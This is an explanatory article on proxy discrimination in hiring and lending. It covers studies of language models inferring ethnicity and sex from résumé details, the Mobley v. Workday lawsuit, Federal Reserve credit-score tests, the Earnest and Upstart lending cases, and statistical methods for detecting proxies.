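| College | Some colleges teach better or select harder | Sex or race, if the college mainly serves one group |
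| Hobbies and clubs | A robotics club suggests technical interest | Sex, ethnicity or religion |

Screening applicants on a feature can harm a group even if the feature doesn't accurately identify the group's members. Suppose 10 percent of applicants have a disability, and 40 percent of those applicants have a long gap in employment, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Only about 31 percent of the applicants with gaps are disabled, so a gap is a poor guide to who has a disability. But an employer that rejects everyone with a gap turns away disabled applicants at four times the rate of others.

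### Résumés without names

An older screening program works from a table with one column per feature, and its developer can delete a column. A language model reads the whole résumé as text, so there is no fixed list of features to delete from. Employers can remove names and contact details first, but the remaining text may still reveal a lot about the applicant.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 job descriptions from Singapore. For each job, they had a language model write one nameless résumé, with small weaknesses so that its score could go up as well as down. They then added a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, and varied only that section. Each résumé got 40 versions of it, five for every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), which made 4,000 variants in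 total. For example, a Malay applicant might volunteer at a mosque, and a male applicant might build computers.

The researchers asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and sex, and scored the guesses with a measure called F1. It combines *precision*, the share of the résumés a model calls Malay that really are Malay, with *recall*, the share of all Malay résumés that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

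If a model labels 100 résumés as Malay, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 Malay résumés, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Tan and colleagues average F1 across the groups. A model that is always right scores 1, and with four groups of equal size, a model that labels every applicant Chinese would score 0.10.

The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex. The researchers also tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with the added details removed one type at a time.

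| Added details left on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. The researchers removed them last, when nothing else on the résumé distinguished the groups, so any model's predictions would then have been guesses. The fall from 0.972 to 0.130 therefore doesn't mean that deleting only languages would hide ethnicity. Sex was harder to infer from any one type of detail, and accuracy rose as more types were combined.

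Tan and colleagues then measured how 18 models treated the applicants. In one test, a model compared each variant with the same résumé minus the added section, and chose one or declared a tie. The gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. In the other test, the model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted the jobs in which each group had a résumé with the top score. The gap between groups on this measure averaged 6.3 points. When the researchers asked for a short explanation before each verdict, both averages rose to 7.2 points, although the gaps narrowed for some models.

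With eight groups, some gap between the best and the worst would appear by chance, but the models' rankings showed moderate to strong agreement. Chinese men most often came first, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to come last.

Some of the details could be relevant to a job, as a robotics club might be. To check this, the researchers tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often in all four. None of the jobs required a particular language, but an employer in a country where three quarters of the people are Chinese might still value Mandarin.

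### The same question without languages

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. Every version listed English as the only language. One version of each résumé had no cultural details. The others suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through community work, activities and interests, with cues that ranged from explicit to subtle.

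Nine publicly downloadable models guessed the intended background 75.7 percent of the time on average. With explicit cues, every model was always right. With subtle cues, the rate ranged from 8.6 percent for the weakest model to 69 percent for the strongest. Deleting the language field would therefore not have hidden these applicants' backgrounds. An employer could also delete the descriptions of community work and interests, but would lose any information they contain about the applicant's abilities.

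Yet background had almost no effect on the scores. Any common difference between minority applicants and their Anglo counterparts was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted everyone, but every résumé met all the mandatory requirements, so this is only weak evidence of how the models would treat borderline applicants.

Chen and Xiao also had the models compare résumés in pairs. When the models had to choose a winner, they selected minority applicants only 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants, but they also tended to pick whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, most models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

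For example, suppose minority applicants win 28 of 100 forced choices and Anglo applicants win 72, a ratio of 0.39. Now suppose 94 of the pairs become ties, each counting as half a win for both sides. If the other six split in the same proportion as before, the ratio rises to 0.95.

Chen and Xiao call the original ratio spurious, and it does greatly exaggerate how differently the models rate the applicants. But an employer with one vacancy has to choose one applicant even when the ratings are tied. If many employers used a model that consistently broke ties against the same group, people in that group could miss out on a lot of jobs.

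Tan and colleagues also allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain the gaps in Singapore. Their study used different models and cues, and its top-score measure is sensitive to small differences. If one résumé scores 86 and the rest score 85, the first ranks top alone, although the average score barely changes.

Both designs can show whether the added text changes a model's output, because nothing else on the résumé differs. They can't show how often discrimination happens in practice, since the applicants were invented and no employer made a decision. They also don't establish why an output changed. A model that marks down mosque volunteering might be inferring ethnicity, or it might give that activity less weight than a robotics club.

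### Recovering a trait and using it

High recovery rates show that a résumé has proxy capacity, but a model may still ignore the trait when it scores the résumé.

A model can also treat groups differently without working out who belongs to which, because groups talk about somewhat different things. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between people and chatbots. They asked a large model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven traits of each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of the traits. In a separate test, three smaller models read a conversation and then recommended a starting salary for a job offer. Their recommendations could differ by $20,000 between conversations, and the topic was the best predictor of the difference. Where the most distinct groups of users differed significantly,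 the average gap was only $342.

A language model can also put information about sex into a résumé. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 anonymous profiles of German job seekers with 40 names and had several models write the résumés. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple program trained on the remaining words could still tell résumés written for women's names from those written for men's. Its AUC was 0.900 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 for a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B.

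The best clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, two gendered words that the researchers had merged into one, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. The qualifications were the same, so the differences came from the names. For the same three models, telling Turkish from German names was close to chance, with AUCs from 0.499 to 0.540. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether these clues would affect an employer's software. They suggest that applicants leave out their names when asking a model to write a résumé.

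### What happens when only the name changes

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested how 14 models respond to names. They gave the models pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, but ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

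Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models to behave may explain the reversal. But only one of their models dates from 2023, so it may not be typical of that period. A model that treats names equally could still respond to languages or volunteering. The newest model in the study came out in April 2026, and many of the 14 models are small or low-cost versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

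### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent lawsuit over AI hiring tools concerns Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was rejected every time.

Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) relays a Reuters account of the claims. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias as Amazon's model did. Workday disputes the claims, and told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's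 qualifications with the employer's requirements and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, models that don't use these traits can still produce unequal results.

Before one early hearing, Judge Rita Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly supplied a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. According to O'Hagan's *Can AI Discriminate?*, Lin wanted to know whether anyone would be liable under Workday's reading of the law. The court has since made several rulings:

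- **July 2024.** Workday can be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, but not as an "employment agency", as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. Lin let the disparate impact claims continue and rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate.
- **May 2025.** Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group. More than 15,000 have done so.
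- **June 2026.** Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as employment gaps, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds.

None of these rulings found that the software discriminates. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation of the law.

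In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. A useful test would compare rejection rates among all applicants, by group, with and without each feature. The data the plaintiffs have obtained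 don't include anyone's age, so this test would be difficult to run for age.

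## What has happened in lending?

Credit scores predict whether people will repay, based on their past borrowing. For decades, nobody could properly check whether the scores relied on proxies for race, because credit records don't include race and American law generally bars lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications. In 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to investigate.

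The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) used the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people from June 2003 and December 2004. The Fed's economists matched almost 80 percent of them to Social Security records, which contain age, sex and usually race. Companies that sell scores keep their formulas secret, so the economists built their own model, imitating industry practice. Their program chose from 312 features, such as the number of late payments and the share of a credit limit in use. The model predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on an account within 18 months.

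The model ranked people from 0 to 100. White people scored 54.2 on average and Black people 25.7. Two commercial scores showed nearly the same gap.

### Testing credit scores for proxies

A gap this large doesn't show whether the score uses proxies. Suppose people with a certain type of account default more often than others. The account may be a sign of financial trouble in every racial group, or it may only be more common in a group that defaults more often for other reasons. With one feature and two groups, a simple linear model gives the feature a weight of

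w = b + c × d

Here b is the difference in default rates between people with and without the account, within the same group. The second term, c, is the difference in default rates between the groups, among people with the same account status. The last term, d, is how much larger one group's share is among people with the account than among people without it.

If b is 0, c is 15 percentage points and d is 0.4, the weight is 6 points, and all of it comes from group membership. The weight is also 6 points if b is 6 points and c is 0, but then none of it comes from group membership. These cases are indistinguishable in a blind model, but adding race separates them, because the weight drops to 0 in the first and stays at 6 points in the second.

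The economists did this in two ways. In the first, they added race while training the model and then scored everyone as if they belonged to the same group. In the second, they trained the model on white people alone and used those weights for everyone. They then repeated the whole process, including feature selection, in case race had affected which features the program selected. *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) gives the detailed results, along with the same tests for sex and age.

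The table shows how average scores changed when they kept the same features but added race or age during training.

| Group | Original average score | Control added | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.2 | Race | +0.15 |
| Black | 25.7 | Race | +0.07 |
| Hispanic | 37.9 | Race | +0.12 |
| Asian | 54.5 | Race | +0.12 |
| Under 30 | 32.4 | Age | −0.34 |
| 62 and over | 67.7 | Age | +1.28 |
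| Recent immigrants | 43.7 | Age | −0.63 |

Controlling for race changed almost nothing. Training on white people alone raised the average Black score by only 0.10 points, compared with a gap of more than 28 points. The results for sex were similar, even though some features based on store accounts were more strongly correlated with being a woman than with falling behind on payments.

The features in this model weren't proxies for race in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, because they predicted default about as well within racial groups as across them. The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other borrowers with similar scores, so the scores didn't exaggerate Black borrowers' risk on average. It had no data on wealth, employment or education, any of which might explain the difference.

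Avery and colleagues report little or no evidence of "disparate impact" by race, but they use the term more narrowly than lawyers do, to mean that a feature gets some or all of its predictive power by serving as a proxy for group membership. In the legal sense, a feature that predicts equally well in every group can still have a disparate impact.

The test also leaves out how people came to have bad credit records. Rice and Swesnik (2014) argue that credit scores have a discriminatory impact because they reflect a divided credit market rooted in housing discrimination. They say many scoring systems measure how risky the loans available to people are, as well as how risky the people are. For instance, a borrower whose neighbourhood has only expensive lenders may miss payments they could have made on a cheaper loan. Both sides could be right, because missed payments can predict default equally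 well for everyone even if discrimination caused more of them in one group.

The results apply to a fairly simple kind of model, which sorted people into three categories and used about ten features for each, all from credit records. A lender that adds location, education or shopping data would have to run the test again.

### Length of credit history

The exception was the average age of a person's accounts. Older people tend to have older accounts, so this feature was strongly correlated with age. The economists expected the feature to become less important when they controlled for age, but it became more important.

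In the formula, b and c × d had opposite signs. Among people of the same age, those with older accounts were considerably safer borrowers. Ignoring age hid part of this relationship and made the feature's weight too small. The original model therefore scored older people slightly too low and younger people slightly too high.

Recent immigrants often have short American credit histories, even if they borrowed and repaid for years in another country, so their records look like those of much younger people. The Federal Reserve found that they repaid better than their scores predicted. Yet controlling for borrowers' age lowered immigrants' scores further, because it gave account age more weight.

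The test can suggest a correction that worsens a feature's harm to another group. Dropping the feature would have helped recent immigrants more. Among people with several accounts and no serious problems on record, it would have raised their average score by 5.7 points relative to people born in the United States. But it would also have removed a strong predictor and lowered the relative scores of older people, which were already slightly too low.

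Avery and colleagues thought the effect on older and younger people was too small to justify either removing the feature or requiring score developers to collect everyone's age. For immigrants, they preferred to add information, such as credit records from the immigrants' home countries.

### Do better models guess race or find other patterns?

Machine-learning models can find more complicated patterns than traditional scoring models. Some of these patterns may reveal race, while others may simply describe risk more accurately. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two using data on American mortgages. They call the first *triangulation*, meaning that a model reconstructs an excluded trait from other features, and the second *flexibility*.

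A more flexible model can widen a gap between groups even without triangulation. Suppose a lender has 200 borrowers from group A and 100 from group B. It predicts default from income alone, and borrowers with the same income default at the same rate in both groups.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in group A | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Borrowers in group B | 60 | 20 | 20 |
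| Actual default rate | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Prediction from a straight line | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Prediction from a flexible model | 10% | 3% | 2% |

The straight line gives group A an average predicted default rate of 4.2 percent and group B 6.6 percent. The flexible model gives 4.0 and 7.0 percent, so the gap grows from 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Adding each borrower's group to the flexible model would not change its predictions, because it already predicts everyone's risk correctly.

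Fuster and colleagues measured the two mechanisms by comparing models that had access to race with models that didn't. If a machine-learning model mostly works by inferring race, a traditional model should produce similar results when it has race as an input. Any difference that remains when both models have race must come from the machine-learning model's flexibility.

Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, machine learning expanded credit overall in the simulated mortgage market but widened differences in interest rates between racial groups. Fuster and colleagues attribute the change in rates mainly to flexibility and to a lesser extent to triangulation.

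If that is right, hiding race more thoroughly would not undo most of the change. A lender could prove that its model never reconstructs race and still charge minority borrowers more than it did with the old model. But the study predicted what lenders would do with a new technology rather than observing their prices. It also covers the models and mortgage data of its time. A newer model with access to bank transactions or written documents might be much better at triangulation.

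### Thin credit files

Short credit records cause the same kind of problem as the short school records described earlier. Lenders call a record with few accounts a *thin file*. Suppose half of all borrowers are reliable and miss 1 percent of their payments, while the other half are risky and miss 10 percent. Each payment is independent of the others. A lender who sees only the payment record should estimate the following:

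| Payment record | Chance that the borrower is reliable |
|---|---|
| 12 payments, none missed | 76% |
| 12 payments, one missed | 22% |
| 60 payments, one missed | 97% |

A single missed payment greatly raises the estimated risk of a borrower with a short credit history but hardly changes the estimate for one with a long history. Even when a short history has no missed payments, it leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether the borrower will repay. These estimates are correct given the available information, so a better algorithm would not improve them.

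Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores in the American mortgage market were noisier predictors of default for historically underserved groups. The scores were about 10 percent less predictive for people in the bottom fifth of the income distribution than for people with higher incomes, according to Stanford's business school.

One possible explanation was that the scoring models fitted the majority and missed patterns specific to minorities. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built models tailored to minority and low-income borrowers, but the scores were barely more accurate. Most of the noise came from the credit records, which were more often thin, meaning they held little data, for these groups. People with thin files and one or two blemishes were especially hard to assess.

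Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for everyone. Differences in approval rates shrank by about half, as did differences in how often lenders misallocated credit. They conclude that noise in the scores is an important cause of unequal access to credit.

To solve this problem, lenders need more information about the people they know least about, rather than a model with a feature deleted or race added. But a person who never gets a loan can't build up a record of repaying one. Fang and colleagues add that a refusal can leave someone without the money needed to become more creditworthy.

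### Earnest and college default rates

Lenders have tried using information about education to assess applicants with little credit history. This is attractive for young borrowers, because a recent graduate may have good prospects despite a short history. It can also make lending decisions reflect unequal access to education.

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, which denied breaking the law. The main feature at issue belonged to Earnest's early refinancing model. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, people had picked that model's variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. The office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the case as one about artificial intelligence, although this model was much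 simpler.

Until 13 September 2017, the lender Earnest scored each applicant partly on the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. The Attorney General alleged that using the default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

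A college's default rate describes other people's behaviour. If 15 percent of the college's borrowers default, the rate can't show whether a particular applicant will be one of them. It also includes students who dropped out, while people who refinance student loans have often graduated and found work. The rate might still improve predictions if graduates of colleges with high default rates tend to earn less.

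The settlement doesn't establish whether the rate was a proxy for race in the Federal Reserve's sense. Establishing that would require comparing applicants of the same race from different colleges. The Attorney General alleged that there were unequal effects and that Earnest had never tested its models for them. Part of the claim relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law whose regulations changed in 2026.

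Rejected applicants would have had trouble finding out that their college had counted against them. When Earnest's employees turned someone down, they chose the official reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out education variables that the models used, so employees picked another reason, according to the Attorney General.

The state also objected to decisions made by underwriters, who could overrule the model until 2018 and might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest later designed a second model partly to replicate decisions from its refinancing business. If those decisions were biased, the new model could have learned the bias from its labels.

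Earnest agreed not to use college default rates or school rankings in its models. It must also test its models every year for compliance with fair lending laws, keep records of their training data and give accurate reasons for rejections. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether using default rates was illegal.

### Upstart and the cost of a fairer model

A dispute over Upstart, an online lending platform, dealt more closely with what a lender should do instead. Upstart's model used applicants' education and employment as well as their credit records. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused the company of "educational redlining". The group had compared loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more for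 a five-year loan of $30,000 than a graduate of New York University.

The comparison showed that an applicant's college could change the price of a loan, but it did not show how Upstart treated real Black applicants overall. Upstart could also argue that considering education helped it approve people whom a traditional credit score would reject.

In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model as an independent monitor. The firm looked for proxies, compared results between groups and tested whether alternative models could reduce the differences. It found that Upstart approved Black applicants at lower rates than white applicants and identified alternatives with smaller gaps.

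The monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt such an alternative. The two sides disagreed about how much predictive accuracy a lender should have to give up for a smaller gap. Suppose an alternative model approves 200 more Black applicants and leads to 15 more defaults, at $8,000 each. That costs $120,000, or $600 for each additional approval. A statistical test can estimate these figures and their uncertainty, but somebody still has to decide whether $600 is too much.

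The disagreement also shows that even when a model passes a proxy test, another model may predict almost as well and produce a smaller gap. Researchers now search systematically for such alternatives.

### Cash-flow data and language models

The Federal Reserve suggested in 2007 that credit records should include rent and other regular bills, partly to help recent immigrants. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also presents fuller credit files as a remedy for the noise that Blattner and Nelson found. Many lenders now look at *cash-flow data*, which come from bank accounts and show when money arrives, how low the balance falls and whether the account holder pays bills on time.

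FinRegLab, an American research organisation, tested cash-flow data from six financial companies in 2019. The data predicted default, and combining them with traditional credit information improved predictions in some cases. The data also appeared to have predictive value within demographic groups, so they weren't merely proxies for race or sex. These results are encouraging for people with little credit history, but the six companies had different products and customers, so the results may not hold for every lender.

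When a model uses bank records, the lowest balance in a month is fairly direct evidence of whether a person could absorb another bill. A list of every shop, place of worship and foreign bank account that receives the person's money may also help to predict default, but it could reveal religion or national origin. A lender could withhold the recipients' names from the model, keep most of the cash-flow information, and check how much accuracy the model lost.

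Language models make this separation harder because they can read a whole application as text. In 2024, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang asked commercial language models to assess mortgage applications based on real American data, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Instructing the models to avoid bias almost eliminated the difference in approvals.

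That experiment gave the models the applicant's race, so it tested direct use of a protected trait rather than the use of proxies. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may respond differently. A test closer to real lending would leave race out and vary the details that might reveal it, as Tan and colleagues did with languages and hobbies on résumés. It would also need to track whether real borrowers repaid, because a model's assessment of an application doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

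## How can proxies be detected?

The Federal Reserve tested its credit score for proxies by adding race to the model. Other tests measure either proxy capacity (how well the features reveal a protected trait) or proxy use (how much a model depends on features that reveal it). Nearly all of these tests require at least a sample of people whose protected trait is recorded.

### Guessing the trait from the features

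The simplest measure of capacity is the correlation between a feature and the trait, but it only picks up straight-line relationships. If a shop's youngest and oldest customers are mostly women and the middle-aged ones are mostly men, age can have no correlation with sex and still reveal it quite well. *Mutual information* can detect relationships of any shape:

I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the trait A, measured in bits, and H(A | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the feature X. For a trait that half the population has, H(A) is 1 bit. A yes/no feature that matches the trait 60 percent of the time provides 0.03 bits of information about it, and one that matches 90 percent of the time provides 0.53 bits.

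To test many features together, an auditor can train a second model to guess the trait, as Ceccon and colleagues did. Instead of AUC, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), scored the guesses by the *balanced error rate*, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

BER = ½ × [P(guess "no" | has the trait) + P(guess "yes" | doesn't have it)]

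Perfect guesses give 0 and coin tosses give 0.5. Always guessing "no" also gives 0.5, however rare the trait is.

This measure is related to the *80 percent rule*, an American rule of thumb under which a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. Suppose an employer hires 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, so the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. We could guess applicants' sex from the decisions alone by assuming that everyone who was hired is a man and everyone who was rejected is a woman. We would be wrong about 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, so the balanced error rate would be 0.40.

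More generally, let β be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. If the process breaks the 80 percent rule, the other group's rate is more than β/0.8, or 1.25β. Guessing group membership from the decisions then has a balanced error rate below (1 − 1.25β + β)/2 = ½ − β/8. When β is 0.3, this bound is 0.4625. So if nobody can guess sex from the features with a balanced error rate below 0.4625, no hiring rule that uses only those features and hires 30 percent of women can break the 80 percent rule.

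An auditor could in principle clear a dataset this way before anyone trains a model on it. But the proof requires the best possible guesser, and the auditor only has the best one they managed to train. A low error rate also doesn't show that a particular model uses what the features reveal.

### Rare values that reveal a lot

Measures that average over everyone can miss a feature value that strongly predicts group membership for a few people. In a well-known American census dataset, 98 percent of the 86 people born in Vietnam are Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 3 percent of the whole sample. The mutual information between being born in Vietnam and belonging to this group is only 0.006, because so few people were born there. The mutual information for being born in the United States is much higher, at 0.035, although knowing that someone was born there does not identify them as Asian.

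These figures come from *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, which Nirek Sharma published in November 2026. Sharma works for Upstart, the lending platform that disagreed with its monitor over fairer models. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

Sharma's *distributional proxy test* looks for the most revealing part of a feature. It flags the feature if, among people with some value or range of values, the group's share reaches a threshold:

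T = B × p / (1 − p + B × p)

Here p is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, measured as the factor by which the value must multiply the odds that someone belongs to the group. If p is 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If B is 19, the odds must rise to 4.75, which corresponds to a share of 4.75/5.75, or about 0.826.

The threshold depends on p because a fixed one would rarely detect proxies for small groups. To reach a share of 95 percent, the odds must rise 19-fold for a group that makes up half the population, but 614-fold for one that makes up 3 percent. With B = 19, the threshold for the smaller group is 37 percent.

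For a numeric feature, the auditor also has to choose how wide the ranges are. If every range contained one person, some range would always have a share of 100 percent. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval, so that a few chance cases don't trigger the test.

To compare the test with older measures, Sharma generated 10,000 records in which 20 percent of people belonged to the group. Three artificial proxies revealed membership in different ways. In the table, a strength of 19 means that the true share in the most revealing range equals the threshold of 0.826.

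| Artificial proxy | Highest share found, strength 19 | Highest share found, strength 40 | AUC, strength 40 | Correlation, strength 40 | Mutual information, strength 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth: the share rises steadily with the feature | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
| Local: members cluster in one range near the middle | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Rare: 1 percent of people have a revealing value | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

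On average, all three fell just short of the threshold at strength 19 and passed it at strength 40. The older measures gave very different figures for proxies of the same strength. However, the comparison understates AUC a little, because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of each numeric feature, which can't pick out a cluster in the middle. A trained model that found the cluster would have an AUC of about 0.72. For the rare value, even a perfect model would reach only about 0.52, because 95 percent of the group's members don't have that value.

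The new test has the opposite weakness. In the census data it flags work as a private household servant, because 94 percent of the 242 people in that job are women. But it doesn't flag being married and living with a spouse, which applies to almost half the sample. Of these people, 89 percent are men, compared with 67 percent overall, so the feature raises the odds of being a man less than fourfold. The test also wouldn't flag any of the 101 weak features described at the start, since each raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Sharma acknowledges that the test checks features one at a time and that several together can reveal a trait.

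The test's result depends heavily on B. When Sharma set B to 3, the test flagged education level in Californian census data from 2018 as a proxy for belonging to "some other race", a census category covering 11.7 percent of the sample. Among people without a high school diploma, the group's share was at least 29 percent, just above the threshold of 28 percent. With B = 19, the threshold would have been 72 percent and education would have passed easily. Sharma suggests that lenders choose B by looking at features they already regard as acceptable, such as credit scores. This would make their decisions more consistent, but it would also take existing practice as the standard.

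### Does the model use what the features reveal?

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* sets one threshold for capacity and another for use. Its detection program goes through a model's code and checks every intermediate calculation, such as whether the applicant lives in one of certain neighbourhoods. It flags a calculation when two numbers are both high enough:

- *Association* is 1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A), where X is the result of the calculation. It equals 1 if the result and the trait determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated.
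- *Influence* is the chance that the decision changes when we replace one random person's result with another's and leave everything else alone.

Scores on the association scale can be low even when a result usually matches the trait. For a trait that half the population has, a yes/no result that matches it 80 percent of the time scores only 0.16, and one that matches it 95 percent of the time scores 0.55.

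Datta and colleagues show why it helps to look inside the model. A bank in a fully segregated city might approve only applicants who are keen to borrow in white neighbourhoods, and only those who aren't keen, and will probably turn the loan down, in Black neighbourhoods. If half of each group is keen, the bank approves 50 percent of both, so comparing approval rates reveals no problem. The detection program would find the step that sorts applicants by neighbourhood, which has an association of 1 with race. If the two groups are equally large, the step's influence is 0.5, because a random swap changes the type of neighbourhood half the time, and each change reverses the decision.

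They also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. One requirement is that proxy use shouldn't disappear when a programmer replaces an input with a formula that computes the same value from other inputs. Their own definition therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the model, so an auditor needs the code, and two programs that make identical decisions can get different verdicts. Someone also has to judge whether each flagged use is justified.

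Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapted the method to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018). A linear model adds up weighted features, Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. They search for a part of this sum, P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ with every α between 0 and 1, for which both of these are high:

association = Cov(P, A)² / (Var(P) × Var(A))

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

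This can catch features that look harmless individually. Suppose each of two features has a squared correlation of only 0.1 with sex, because each mixes sex with a lot of noise. If the noise raises one feature by as much as it lowers the other, it cancels out when the model adds them, and the sum correlates perfectly with sex. If this sum has a variance of 4 and the model's predictions have a variance of 16, the influence is 0.25. There are infinitely many partial sums, but Yeom and colleagues show that a standard optimisation method can search them efficiently. They tried it on two law enforcement datasets with different levels of racial disparity, and report that the proxies it found helped explain the disparities.

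An auditor without access to the code can test the model on altered data. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) alter the other features until they no longer reveal the trait, then measure how much accuracy the model loses on the altered data. If accuracy falls from 80 to 74 percent, the trait's indirect influence is six percentage points. Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019) extend the idea to individual predictions by training a neural network to separate the trait from everything else in each record, then measuring how much the trait contributes to one person's score.

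These audits depend on how well the auditor can learn the links between the trait and the other features, as Datta and colleagues point out. A large loss of accuracy may also have an innocent explanation. Altering the sickle cell test so that it no longer revealed race would ruin the diagnosis, although the test is a perfectly good reason for it. (Some researchers try to separate such cases with a causal diagram.)

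A newer approach uses logic instead of statistics. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the model's decision. They then check whether everyone who fits those facts has the same protected trait. In their example from German credit data, a model rates an applicant called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation mentions his age, savings, previous loan, marital status and reason for borrowing, but not his sex. However, it fits only men, because he is single and wants to buy a car, and the data contain no single women borrowing for a car.

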